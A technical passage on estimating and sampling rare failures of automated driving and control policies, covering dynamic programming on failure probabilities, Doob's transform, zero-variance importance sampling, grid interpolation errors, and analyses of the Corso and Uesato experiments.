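Suppose the gap in the braking example is 9 and the run lasts nine steps, so that the car crashes only if the car ahead brakes at every step. The probability of a crash is then $0.1^9$, or one in a billion, and a million Monte Carlo rollouts would almost certainly contain no crash. They would also be of little use to a method that learns from near misses, because the car ahead brakes only about once per rollout on average. The backward calculation covers 81 states, one for each combination of nine gaps and nine possible numbers of steps left, and computes two products per state. Those 162 products give the tester the exact failure probability and a sampler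 that makes the car ahead brake at every step.

The amount of computation depends on the number of states and disturbances, not on how rare the failure is. If the probability of braking fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the crash would become $10^{18}$ times rarer, but the tester would still need 162 products. Some states may be unreachable from a given start. In a run that begins with a gap of 9 and nine steps left, the number of steps left can never exceed the gap, which rules out 36 of the 81 states. The values of those 36 states matter only to a tester interested in other starting conditions.

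The backward calculation doesn't miss rare crashes because it sums the probabilities exactly, and a forward calculation can do the same. A tester could start with probability 1 on the initial state, spread it over the possible states after each step, and add up the probability that reaches $E$. This gives the correct failure rate from that initial state, but not the probability of failure from the states along the way, which the proposal policy needs at every step.

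### Policies with memory

The Markov assumption fails when the policy under test depends on past information that the state doesn't include. Suppose the following car in the braking example stays alert for one step after the car ahead brakes, and further braking during that step doesn't change the gap. The only three-step sequence that then leads to a crash is braking, no braking, braking, which has a probability of 0.009.

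With a gap of 1 and one step left, the failure probability is now 0.1 if the policy is not alert and 0 if it is. If the tester leaves alertness out of the state, both cases must share a value, and the average over the ways of getting there is 0.047. Using values calculated backward from this average, the sampler makes the car ahead brake at the first step with probability 0.53. The remaining 47% of rollouts can no longer crash, but the sampler still makes the car ahead brake at the last two steps because its state doesn't include alertness. Some of the rollouts with braking at the first step also fail to crash, because the second braking comes too soon. In total, only 47% of the rollouts crash.

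The solution is to add a state variable that records whether the policy is alert. The sampler then brakes at the first step, waits, brakes again, and crashes every time. This doubles the number of states here, and the number grows quickly with the amount the policy remembers. If a policy estimates the speeds of other cars from several past sensor readings, the state may have to include all of those readings or the estimates themselves.

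The junction policy in the 2020 experiments has no such memory and computes its acceleration from the current positions, speeds and turn signals. But the other driver has a hidden intention to turn or go straight, so two scenes that look identical can develop differently. The policy under test isn't given this intention, but the tester's state has to include it. Corso and colleagues list position, speed, turn signal and lane as the variables for each vehicle, but don't say whether the lane variable also encodes the intended path. If it doesn't, their state is not fully Markov, and even a perfect calculation on it would average over the two intentions.

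The same remedy works when the definition of failure depends on what happened earlier in a run, such as how long the car has been breaking driving rules. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that adding a running total to the state solves this problem in general.

### Randomness outside the tester's control

The same 2022 paper describes determinism as a common assumption in safety testing that may not hold in general. A simulator may add its own noise to tyre grip or sensor readings without giving the tester any control over it. The failure probability still exists, and the Bellman equation needs only a second average, over the next states that can follow each disturbance:

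$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, x)\, v(s').$$

The tester can still choose the disturbances, but randomness in the simulator then determines the next state. In the original braking example, suppose that noise in the simulator means the gap closes only half the times the car ahead brakes. Even if the tester makes that car brake at all three steps, only half the rollouts crash. No proposal policy can do better, so none can reproduce the failure distribution, in which every run fails.

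Weighted estimates of the failure rate remain correct on average. Corso and colleagues showed in 2022 that the simulator's transition probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight. The estimates can still vary widely, as a one-step example shows. The other car either speeds up or holds its speed, with equal probability. Speeding up always causes a crash, while holding speed leads to one 1% of the time because of a random fault in the simulator. The failure rate is therefore 0.505.

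The natural extension of the proposal policy multiplies each disturbance's probability by the average failure probability that follows it. It draws the speedup 99% of the time, and each resulting crash has a weight of 0.505. On the rare occasions when it draws a steady speed and the fault occurs, the crash has a weight of 50.5. The variance of one rollout's contribution to the estimate is 0.25, exactly the same as in Monte Carlo testing. The rule has lost its whole advantage. A sampler that draws the speedup only ten times as often as the steady speed reduces the variance to about 0.05. (These figures are calculated here.)

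A better solution is to turn the fault into a disturbance. If the tester can switch the fault on and off and knows its probability, determinism holds again and every crash has a weight of 0.505. Corso and colleagues recommend building the test this way, using variables with known distributions to control the simulator's randomness. They also cite an earlier result that importance sampling estimates have less variance when the controlled variables have more influence on the next state. But each additional source of randomness multiplies the number of disturbances to consider at every step.

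### Access to the simulator

Because the method treats the policy under test as a black box, a company could supply its driving software without the source code, though it would also have to supply many other things.

Dynamic programming requires starting the simulator from arbitrary states. If the software has memory, that memory is part of the state, so the tester must be able to set it too. To draw disturbances from $\pi$, the tester also has to know where each possible disturbance would lead. In the left-turn scene, this means trying all seven disturbances at every step of the rollout, and returning the simulator to the current state after each trial, before choosing one.

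Corso and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that runs can start anywhere. They trained a neural network on complete rollouts to estimate the failure probability for each pair of state and disturbance. The sampler can use these estimates to compare disturbances without any trial steps. The drawback is that the network has to learn from simulated runs, and enough of them must end in or near failure.

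### Doob's transform

The mathematics behind the proposal policy long predates driving simulators. According to *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014), Joseph Doob was the first to study Markov processes under the condition that a particular event happens. He began by asking how a particle moving at random within an interval moves if it leaves at one chosen end.

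A discrete version of his problem needs only a coin. A marker on a line numbered from 0 to 10 moves one place left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. From place $k$, its probability of finishing at 10 is $k/10$. Given that it does finish at 10, it moves right from place $k$ with probability

$$0.5 \times \frac{(k+1)/10}{k/10} = \frac{k+1}{2k}.$$

Given that the walk ends at 10, the probability of moving right is 0.6 in the middle of the line and 1 at place 1, where a move to the left would end the walk at 0. If 10 stands for a crash and 0 for a safe ending, the formula for this probability is the proposal policy.

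Doob's general construction, the h-transform, takes a function $h$ of the state and changes the transition probabilities to

$$\hat p(s' \mid s) = p(s' \mid s)\,\frac{h(s')}{h(s)}, \qquad \text{where } h(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\,h(s').$$

*Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021) gives these formulas for discrete-time processes, with $h$ also depending on time. The condition on $h$ is the third line of the Bellman equation. The first two lines set the values in the end states, and those values determine which event the new process is certain to reach. Setting $h = v$ gives the failure distribution.

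Surprisingly, the conditioned process in Doob's result is still Markov. The current state is therefore enough to choose early disturbances that lead to a distant failure, because $h$ summarises everything about the future that matters. *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes* (2026) describes the continuous case, in which the transform adds a drift towards the chosen event and leaves the strength of the noise unchanged.

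*Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) explains that the new process's trajectories have the same distribution as the original process's trajectories after discarding those that don't meet the condition. In the braking example, a tester could run 1,000 Monte Carlo rollouts, keep the 28 or so that crash, and have a fair sample of the failure distribution. The proposal policy samples from the same distribution without running the 972 or so rollouts that don't crash.

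Doob's transform changes the probabilities of the next states directly, whereas a tester can usually change only the probabilities of disturbances. In a deterministic simulator, the current state and the disturbance determine the next state, so changing the disturbance probabilities is enough. If the simulator adds its own noise, the transform still describes the failing runs correctly, but the tester cannot apply it.

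### Zero-variance sampling

Statisticians derived the same formula from importance sampling, where the ideal proposal is the failure distribution. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) calls the result "somewhat useless" because that distribution depends on the unknown failure rate. *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent Markov chains* raises the same difficulty.

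For a Markov process, we can replace the unknown probability with an approximation in each state. *Path-ZVA* (2018) applies this idea to highly reliable systems. It multiplies each transition probability by $v(z)$, an estimate of the probability that the rare event follows from the next state $z$, then rescales the results to sum to one. The variance is zero if the estimates are exact. *Path-ZVA* attributes the approach to L'Ecuyer and Tuffin, who published it in 2008, twelve years before the work on the left turn.

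The zero-variance idea also applies to quantities other than the probability of an event. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (2018) applies it to the expected total of rewards collected along the way. This suggests a way to account for severity in a driving test. If a tester gives a scraped bumper an end value of 1 and a serious crash 50, the Bellman equation computes expected damage instead of failure probability. The fractions in the proof then cancel to leave the end value divided by $v(s_0)$, so the sampler draws each crash in proportion to its probability times its severity. This application is an inference from the mathematics, and Corso and colleagues did not try it.

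*Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) derives computable expressions for the ideal distribution in two special cases. It also covers the committor function, which in molecular simulation is the probability that a molecule reaches one set of states before another. If the first set is crashes and the second is safe endings, the committor is $v$.

### Aircraft conflicts

Kochenderfer used the formula for aircraft ten years before he and his co-authors applied it to driving. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), he, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues wanted to compute when a warning system should tell a pilot to climb or descend, which partly required estimating the probability of a conflict from the current state. In their simplified encounter, two aircraft approach each other while random vertical accelerations disturb their paths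 every second. A conflict occurs if they are less than 100 feet apart vertically when they pass.

They gave conflict states a value of 1 and repeatedly applied the Bellman equation on a grid, holding the pilot's instruction fixed. They also stated that the ideal distribution for the random acceleration at each step is its normal probability density times the probability of conflict in the next state. This is the proposal policy of 2020, except that it uses continuous accelerations instead of seven discrete disturbances.

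Exact sampling was impractical because the accelerations were continuous, so Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated only the mean of the ideal distribution, using a few selected accelerations. They then sampled from a bell curve centred on that mean with the original spread, which makes conflicts more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

In their 2010 comparison, importance sampling converged faster than Monte Carlo testing in every state they tried. They used up to 1,000 simulated trajectories per state, and 10,000 where the probability of a conflict was around one in a thousand. The most consistent proposal distribution came from an approximate formula that projects the aircraft's positions forward as a bell curve, not from dynamic programming. The formula was inaccurate when the pilot had to climb or descend, but importance sampling with it still gave estimates with little scatter. So a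 proposal can be useful even when the conflict probabilities behind it are rough, at least in an encounter this simple.

In the same year, Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams presented *Improved Monte Carlo Sampling for Conflict Probability Estimation* at an aerospace conference. Corso and colleagues cite that paper as similar to their own, but cite nothing on Doob's transform or on zero-variance sampling for Markov chains. That older work already contained the mathematics behind their proposal policy, including the fact that its rollouts follow the failure distribution. Their contribution was to use that mathematics to generate crashes of a driving policy, and to look for ways of computing $v$ in scenes with more vehicles.

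In the aircraft study, the dynamic programming estimates of the conflict probability were also sometimes quite poor, which Kochenderfer and colleagues blamed on the coarse grid. A finer grid improved the estimates but required many more states, which is the main practical obstacle.

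## Computing failure probabilities on a grid for two vehicles

The states of the braking example fit in a short table, but the positions and speeds of two cars at a junction vary continuously. In 2020, Corso and colleagues computed the failure probability $v(s)$ only at grid points and estimated it elsewhere. They used 15 positions, 15 speeds, 2 lanes and 2 turn-signal settings for each vehicle, or 900 combinations, so a pair of vehicles has $900^2 = 810{,}000$ grid points (calculated here).

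They call the method local approximation dynamic programming. It is local because the estimate for any state depends only on the grid points around that state. The textbook chapter *Approximate Value Functions* contrasts it with global methods, which fit a single formula, such as a polynomial, to the whole range of states.

### Interpolating after one simulated step

For each grid point, the tester sets both cars to the state at that point and simulates one time step, once for each disturbance. In the left-turn scene, this gives seven next states per grid point, and hardly any of them fall exactly on another grid point.

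Suppose, for illustration, that the grid positions are 7 metres apart and the grid speeds 2 metres per second apart. The other car starts at a grid point with a speed of 14 metres per second. (The example ignores any acceleration that the car's own driving model adds.) In one step of 0.18 seconds it moves 2.52 metres, or 36% of the way to the next grid position. With a medium speedup it also gains 0.27 metres per second, or 13.5% of the way to the next grid speed. Linear interpolation combines the values at the four surrounding grid points, and the nearest ones count most:

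| Grid point | Weight |
|---|---|
| Same position, same speed | 0.64 × 0.865 = 0.55 |
| Next position, same speed | 0.36 × 0.865 = 0.31 |
| Same position, next speed | 0.64 × 0.135 = 0.09 |
| Next position, next speed | 0.36 × 0.135 = 0.05 |

In general, the estimate is

$$v(s') \approx \sum_j \beta_j(s')\,\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the value stored at grid point $j$ and the weights $\beta_j$ are never negative and add up to 1. With two cars there are four continuous variables, so each next state lies in a four-dimensional box with $2^4 = 16$ corners. Simplex interpolation divides each box into the higher-dimensional equivalent of triangles and needs only five corners. The lanes and turn signals have two settings each and need no interpolation.

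Using the value of the nearest grid point would be simpler, but it fails badly on a grid this coarse. The car in the example moves 2.52 metres, less than half the spacing, so the nearest position is the one it started from, and in the calculation it would never move. The same would happen to any car slower than about 19 metres per second, and the medium speedup would have no effect either.

Davies encountered this problem in *Multidimensional Triangulation and Interpolation for Reinforcement Learning* (1996). One of his test cases was a two-link robot arm that had to swing its hand up to a given height, a problem with four continuous variables, as in the two-vehicle case. Without interpolation, the calculation often failed to converge. On a grid with ten points per variable, the controller needed about 44,000 steps to reach the goal without interpolation, about 1,100 with linear interpolation,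 and about 3,000 with simplex interpolation. Simplex interpolation took roughly half as long to compute as linear interpolation.

Corso and colleagues don't say which interpolation method they used or what ranges of position and speed their grid covered. *LocalFunctionApproximation.jl* (2018), a software package from Kochenderfer's laboratory (sisl), offers linear, simplex and nearest-neighbour interpolation. A spacing of 7 metres is a reasonable guess, since it would spread 15 positions over about 100 metres of road.

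### Sweeping until the values settle

Once the tester has the next states and their weights, the Bellman equation becomes an update rule for the stored values:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_x p(x \mid s_i) \sum_j \beta_j(s'_{i,x})\,\theta_j.$$

Here $s'_{i,x}$ is the state that follows grid point $i$ after disturbance $x$. The value stays fixed at 1 for crash states and 0 for safe end states. All other grid points start at 0, and one sweep updates all of them.

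The braking example needed only one sweep because its state included the number of steps left. The junction state, as Corso and colleagues describe it, does not include this number. A car waiting at the junction can remain in the same state from one step to the next, so no order of calculation gets every value right in one sweep, and the tester has to repeat it. The first sweep gives positive values to states one step from a crash, and the second does the same for states two steps away. If each sweep uses only the values from the previous one, the value stored after $k$ sweeps is the grid's estimate of the probability of a crash within $k$ steps.

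The next states and weights are the same in every sweep, so the tester can calculate them once, as Davies did. For the two cars, this takes 5.67 million single simulation steps, and the sweeps need no further simulation.

Davies cites a 1995 proof by G. Gordon that repeated updates converge when the approximation is a local average of this kind. He adds that the same updates are often unstable with a neural network. Even when the updates converge, the tester has to decide when to stop. If the tester stops when no value changes by more than 0.001, a state with a true failure probability of 0.0005 may still have the value 0, in which case the sampler will never enter it. Corso and colleagues do not report a stopping rule or the number of sweeps.

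Convergence also doesn't mean that the values are right. The interpolation weights add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities. The sweeps therefore find the exact failure probability for a different scene, in which the cars jump at random from one grid point to another. In the example above, the other car jumps 7 metres forward with probability 0.36 and otherwise stays where it is. It moves 2.52 metres per step on average, which is correct, but its position becomes more and more uncertain. After ten steps, the real car has moved 25.2 metres. The position in the grid calculation has the same mean and a standard deviation of about 11 metres, which is more than two car lengths. Halving the spacing to 3.5 metres reduces that to about 5 metres. (These figures are calculated here for the assumed spacing.)

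### What a coarse grid does to the sampler

The braking example shows how this blurring affects the search for crashes. The run starts with a gap of 2 and three steps left. Suppose the tester stores values only for gaps of 1 and 3, and averages them to estimate the value for a gap of 2.

| State (gap, steps left) | Exact $v$ | Coarse grid |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0.05 (interpolated) |
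| (3, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| (2, 2) | 0.01 | 0.0975 (interpolated) |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 0.005 |

With a gap of 2 and one step left, no crash is possible, but the grid gives that state a failure probability of 0.05. The error then spreads backward. With two steps left, the grid value is almost ten times too high, and at the starting condition it is 0.143 instead of 0.028.

The grid overestimates the failure probability at a gap of 2, so the sampler often delays braking too long. It makes the car ahead brake at the first step with probability 0.18 instead of 0.68. If that car doesn't brake at the first step, the sampler makes it brake at the second with probability 0.18 instead of 1. After that, it is usually too late to cause a crash. Overall, 33% of the rollouts crash, which is about 12 times the rate in Monte Carlo testing and a third of the rate that exact values would give.

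The mix of crashes also changes. The sequence that starts without braking accounts for 46% of crashes instead of 32%, and two immediate brakings account for 29% instead of 36%. So one rough approximation lowers the crash rate and distorts the failure distribution. The crashes are still genuine, because the rollouts run in the real simulator and use the grid only to choose disturbances.

### The boundary between a crash and a near miss

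Grid errors are worst where a small change in position separates a crash from a near miss. Suppose the turning car is blocking the other car's lane, and the cars collide if their centres are within 4 metres of each other along the road. Then $v$ is 1 over an 8-metre stretch and 0 on either side.

If the grid points are 7 metres apart and one of them lies in the middle of this stretch, only that point has the value 1. Interpolation then gives 0.57 at 3 metres from that point, where a crash is certain, and 0.29 at 5 metres, where the cars miss each other. If the whole grid moves by 3.5 metres, two points lie inside the stretch. The interpolated value is then 1 between them and stays above 0 up to 10.5 metres from the middle of the stretch. Adding up the values along the road gives the equivalent of 7 metres of certain crash for the first grid and 14 for the second, although the true figure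 is 8. With points 10 metres apart, the stretch could fall between two of them and be left out of the calculation.

Values that are too high waste some rollouts, because the sampler steers towards near misses. A value of 0 where a crash is possible is worse, because the sampler then never produces that crash. The tester can catch some of these cases by checking whether the single simulated step from a grid point ends in a collision and, if it does, using the value 1 instead of interpolating. This check doesn't help with states further from the crash.

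According to the planning text *Using interpolation for continuous state spaces*, how fast such calculations converge to the right answer depends on how densely the points cover the space and on Lipschitz conditions, which limit how quickly a function can change. A jump from 0 to 1 violates any Lipschitz condition. Davies found that jumps in the value function can harm results even on very fine two-dimensional grids.

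Refining the grid slightly doesn't reliably help either. Davies tried every size from 8 to 15 points per variable on the robot arm. With linear interpolation, the number of steps to the goal ranged from 1,136 to 3,340, and the grid with 10 points gave the best result. The grid with 15 points, the number that Corso and colleagues later used for positions and speeds, needed 1,802. Davies attributed the variation to where the cell boundaries fell. His controllers were choosing the best action rather than computing a probability, but how well a grid represents a crash boundary also depends on where its cells fall.

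Extra grid points are more useful where $v$ changes quickly. Davies mentions variable-resolution grids, and *Approximate Value Functions* suggests running simulations to find the states that matter most. For a safe driving policy, those simulations would need a sampler that already produces near misses, since ordinary rollouts rarely come close to a crash.

### The junction experiment

In the 2020 experiment, Corso and colleagues ran the left-turn scene from a range of starting conditions. Both cars followed the same modified intelligent driver model, with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s².

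At every step, a car first computes its acceleration from the distance to any car ahead. If it doesn't have right of way and the junction is closer than the car ahead, it then applies the junction rule. Traffic on the through road has priority over cars turning onto it, and right turns have priority over left turns. To apply the rule, the car predicts the other car's route from its turn signal and its arrival time from its current speed.

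This prediction is the weak point because it assumes that the other car will keep its present speed, so a car that accelerates arrives earlier than predicted. A disturbance adds to the driving model's chosen acceleration for one step and has a small effect. A car 40 metres away at a steady 14 metres per second reaches the junction in 2.86 seconds, and a single medium speedup shortens that by only 0.05 seconds. One such speedup can cause a crash only if the turning car has accepted a gap that was barely large enough. In the crash that Corso and colleagues illustrate, the cars have collided by 1.80 seconds, after ten steps.

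Corso and colleagues compared four ways of drawing the seven disturbances: Monte Carlo testing, uniform importance sampling (which gives all seven the same probability), the cross-entropy method, and the proposal policy with values of $v$ from the grid. For each method, they computed the crash rate from 1,000 rollouts and the log-likelihood from 100 crashes.

| Sampling method (2020) | Share of rollouts that crashed | Mean log-likelihood of the crashes |
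|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | 0.008 ± 0.003 | −0.311 ± 0.029 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 0.050 ± 0.007 | −5.291 ± 0.065 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 ± 0.003 | −0.452 ± 0.038 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.167 ± 0.012 | −0.656 ± 0.021 |

### What the log-likelihoods measure

The log-likelihoods appear to be averages per time step, although Corso and colleagues don't specify this. They are too close to zero to be totals for whole runs. A single medium speedup contributes $\log 0.01 = -4.6$, but the crashes from Monte Carlo testing have a mean of −0.311. The uniform sampler's reported figure of −5.291 also fits a per-step average. The sampler draws all seven disturbances equally often, so its average per step should be close to the mean of their log-probabilities, which is −5.27.

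The spread supports this reading too. Corso and colleagues describe the ± figures as standard deviations, but for the crash rates they match the standard error of a proportion from 1,000 rollouts. For the log-likelihoods, a standard error of 0.065 over 100 crashes is about what the uniform sampler would give if its crashes took 13 steps, or 2.4 seconds, on average. If 0.065 were the standard deviation across crashes, the runs would have to last about 1,300 steps, or four minutes. (Both checks are calculations made here.)

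The averages are easier to interpret as frequencies of disturbances. If every disturbance were a medium one, −0.311 would correspond to about one disturbance in 16 steps and −0.656 to about one in 7. Ordinary driving under the disturbance model has one in 42. The crashes from dynamic programming are therefore somewhat less plausible than those from Monte Carlo testing, but far more plausible than those from the uniform sampler, which disturbs six steps out of seven.

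### Why only one rollout in six crashed

With exact values of $v$, every rollout from a start that allows a crash would end in a crash. In the experiment, only 16.7% of the sampler's rollouts did.

The shortfall has two possible explanations. The grid values may be wrong, as in the coarse braking example, where a sampler that should always have caused a crash did so in 33% of rollouts. Or many of the starts may have been safe whatever the other car did, for instance because it had already passed the junction. A perfect sampler would also score 0.167 if one start in six allowed a crash, while approximation error would account for the whole shortfall if every start did. Corso and colleagues don't describe how they drew the starts or report results that would separate the two explanations.

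When the grid gives a failure probability of 0 for all seven next states, the formula for the proposal policy divides zero by zero. The program then needs another rule for choosing a disturbance, which the paper doesn't provide. The state may also leave out the other driver's hidden intention to turn, in which case some of the error would remain even on the finest grid.

A tester could tell the explanations apart by starting all the rollouts from conditions in which Monte Carlo testing has produced a crash. A crash is possible from those starts, so any rate below 1 would be due to errors in the values or in the state. The grid also gives an estimate of the failure rate, the average of $v(s_0)$ over the starts. Comparing this with the 0.008 from Monte Carlo testing would show whether the values were roughly right overall. Corso and colleagues didn't report that average.

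### Whether the crashes follow the failure distribution

The crashes from Monte Carlo testing follow the failure distribution $f$. If the new sampler reproduced $f$, its crashes would have the same mean log-likelihood, apart from sampling error. The means are −0.656 and −0.311, and the difference is between nine and ten standard errors (calculated here from the reported figures), which is too large to be due to chance.

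Errors in the grid might explain the result at the junction. In the braking problem, the coarse-grid sampler waited too long because it overestimated the chance of a crash from states where one was no longer possible. At the junction, a sampler with a similar bias could skip an ordinary medium speedup early in the run and then need a rarer disturbance to cause the crash. Corso and colleagues didn't analyse the disturbance sequences in a way that would confirm this.

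The choice of starts could also produce a gap, even if $v$ were exact. Suppose half the rollouts start where a medium speedup at one particular step causes a crash, and the other half start where a crash takes medium speedups at three particular steps. The failure probability is 0.01 for the first kind of start and $10^{-6}$ for the second, so nearly all the crashes in Monte Carlo testing come from the first kind. A perfect sampler crashes every time, so half its crashes come from the second kind. In runs of 13 steps, its mean log-likelihood per step would be about 0.34 lower than Monte Carlo's, almost exactly the gap in the experiment. This example is deliberately extreme, and it shows only that comparing means can't show what caused the gap when the starts vary. For a clean test, both methods would have to use the same single start.

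The experiment shows that the grid helps find plausible crashes, but not that these crashes occur in the right proportions. An engineer who ranked failure modes by counting the generated crashes could get the wrong order. Importance weights can correct the proportions among the crashes that the sampler can produce.

### The size of the gain

Dynamic programming found crashes about 21 times as often as Monte Carlo testing. This factor is uncertain because Monte Carlo testing found only eight crashes. The 95% interval for the Monte Carlo crash rate is about 0.0035 to 0.016, which corresponds to a factor between 11 and 48 (calculated here).

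Corso and colleagues conclude that they found one to two orders of magnitude more failures than the importance sampling baselines. For two cars, that is true of the cross-entropy method, where the factor is about 19, but not of uniform importance sampling, where it is only 3.3. The crash count alone makes the uniform sampler look better than it is, because few engineers would change a driving policy over crashes as unlikely as the ones it finds. In a run of 13 steps, its average log-likelihood corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-30}$, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for dynamic programming.

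The cross-entropy method produced nine crashes, barely more than the eight from Monte Carlo testing. The description suggests that its sampler used the same disturbance probabilities in every state, which would help explain the small gain. By the method's own criterion, the best such sampler draws each disturbance as often as it occurs in real crashes. Judging by the log-likelihood of the Monte Carlo crashes, that would be roughly one disturbance in 16 steps. This sampler can make speedups more common, but it can't concentrate them just after the turning car commits to its turn.

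Corso's 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, also attributes the advantage over baseline importance sampling to the use of the state, and states that the size of the state space may limit the approach. With 900 combinations per vehicle, adding a third car to the junction would raise the number of grid points from 810,000 to 729 million. The sampler that Corso and colleagues trained on complete rollouts in 2022 gave more accurate failure estimates than several baselines on a control task.

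## Where failures begin: mapping starting conditions

In their 2020 two-car experiment, Corso and colleagues used the grid of failure probabilities to choose disturbances during each rollout. Any state can serve as a starting condition $s_0$, so plotting the grid's values $v(s_0)$ for the possible starts would map where the policy is at risk, without further simulation. For instance, with the turning car waiting at the junction, the map would give the probability of a crash for every distance and speed of the other car. The 2020 paper contains no such map and reports only crash rates averaged over a range of starts.

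### Three maps

A map of $v(s_0)$ gives the risk at each start, but not how often that start comes up in traffic. That is a separate map, $p(s_0)$. Combining the two shows where actual failures begin:

$$q(s_0) = \frac{p(s_0)\,v(s_0)}{P(\text{failure})}, \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{s_0} p(s_0)\,v(s_0).$$

$P(\text{failure})$ is now an average over all starting conditions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines the same quantity for automated vehicles as the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario.

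Suppose the starting gap in the braking example is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the run again lasts three steps. From a gap of 1, the car crashes if the car ahead brakes at least once, so $v = 1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. From a gap of 3, it crashes only if the car ahead brakes at all three steps, so $v = 0.001$.

| Starting gap | How common, $p(s_0)$ | Risk, $v(s_0)$ | Share of failures, $q(s_0)$ |
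|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.271 | 90.3% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.028 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

The overall failure probability is 0.1. If short gaps were rarer, with gaps of 1, 2 and 3 making up 1%, 9% and 90% of starts, their shares of failures would be 44%, 41% and 15%. The risk column would stay the same, so a tester who gets better traffic data can update $q(s_0)$ without repeating the backward calculation.

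An engineer needs $v(s_0)$ to decide when the car should not pull out, because the car will already be in a particular situation when it has to choose. Deciding which repair would prevent the most crashes requires $q(s_0)$.

A high $v(s_0)$ doesn't always indicate a fault in the policy, since from some starting states no driver could avoid a collision. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, call a scenario solvable if at least one policy could get through it safely. They apply this test to training scenarios, but it would be just as useful for interpreting a risk map.

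### Drawing the start as well as the disturbances

The proof that the proposal policy reproduces the failure distribution applies only to a single fixed start. Suppose a tester starts rollouts from each of the three gaps equally often and applies the exact proposal policy. Every rollout crashes, so each gap accounts for a third of the crashes. A gap of 3 should account for only 0.3%, so the sample over-represents it about a hundredfold. The error is easy to miss because the different crashes within each gap still occur in the right proportions.

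The correct procedure has two stages. The tester draws the start from $q(s_0)$ and then runs the proposal policy from there. The probability of getting a particular start and failing trajectory is

$$\frac{p(s_0)\,v(s_0)}{P(\text{failure})} \times \frac{p(\tau \mid s_0)}{v(s_0)} = \frac{p(s_0)\,p(\tau \mid s_0)}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

The two values of $v(s_0)$ cancel, which leaves the failure distribution over starts and trajectories together.

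If there are too many starts to list, the tester can draw them from $p(s_0)$ and keep each with probability $v(s_0)$ divided by the largest value on the map. In the example, this keeps every start with a gap of 1, about 10% of those with a gap of 2, and 0.4% of those with a gap of 3. Rejecting a start takes almost no computation because the tester only looks up a value. If the tester has already generated crashes from starts drawn from $p(s_0)$, weighting each crash by the $v(s_0)$ of its start corrects the sample.

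Errors in the map affect both stages. The coarse grid from the earlier example, which stores values only for gaps of 1 and 3, gives 0.271, 0.143 and 0.014 for the three starts. An engineer reading that map would conclude that a third of all failures begin at a gap of 2, when the true figure is 9%. The crashes that the sampler produces are closer to the truth, with 85%, 15% and 0.6% beginning at the three gaps. The sampler starts too many rollouts at gaps of 2 and 3, but most of those rollouts don't crash. (These figures are calculated here.)

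### A predictor trained on weaker agents

The backward calculation needs a small state and a simulator that can start from any state. A tester who has neither can run complete rollouts from many starting conditions, record which ones fail, and fit a function that predicts failure from the starting condition alone. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2018. Their tester chooses the starting condition but neither controls nor observes any later randomness. They try to learn the probability of failure given the starting condition, $v(s_0)$.

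A good policy provides few failures to learn from. The simulated humanoid's controller fell so rarely that collecting enough falls would have taken far more episodes than training had. Uesato's team therefore used the existing records of that training, when weaker versions of the same controller fell more often, so the predictor required no new rollouts. They left out the earliest part of training, when the controller failed very frequently. Their neural network predicted failures from the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the learning algorithm was adding to the controller's actions.

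They tested the method in two simulators. In the driving simulator, a car raced alone around a track and failed if it hit a wall. The starting condition was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. In the other, a humanoid began in a random standing pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the controller only on the track or pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller failed.

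| Result (2018) | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, Monte Carlo testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five controllers. The time saving was smaller because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including training, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where random testing took about three days.

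A simpler method is to replay the starts that caused failures during training. On the humanoid, this needed a median of 10,000 episodes, far fewer than random testing. But a controller can learn to handle those particular starts and still fail elsewhere. For one of the five humanoid controllers, no stored start led to a fall.

The lower rows of the table give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence. The reductions are 14-fold and 34-fold, far smaller than for search, because a rate estimate has to account for every region where failures begin, while a search can stop at the first failure.

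Drawing starts from $q(s_0)$ is ideal for estimating the rate if the tester also controls the disturbances. Uesato and colleagues control only the start, and they prove that it is then best to draw starts in proportion to $p(s_0)\sqrt{v(s_0)}$. In the braking example with equally common gaps, one rollout's contribution to the estimate has a variance of 0.09 under Monte Carlo testing. Drawing starts from $q(s_0)$ while the car ahead brakes at its normal rate leaves the variance at 0.09, because a rare crash from a gap of 3 then has a weight of 100. The square-root distribution reduces that weight to about 8 and the variance to 0.048 (calculated here).

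The team also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid controller. Monte Carlo testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those. The version the team selected using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using Monte Carlo testing. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor strategy.

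### When old failures are a poor guide

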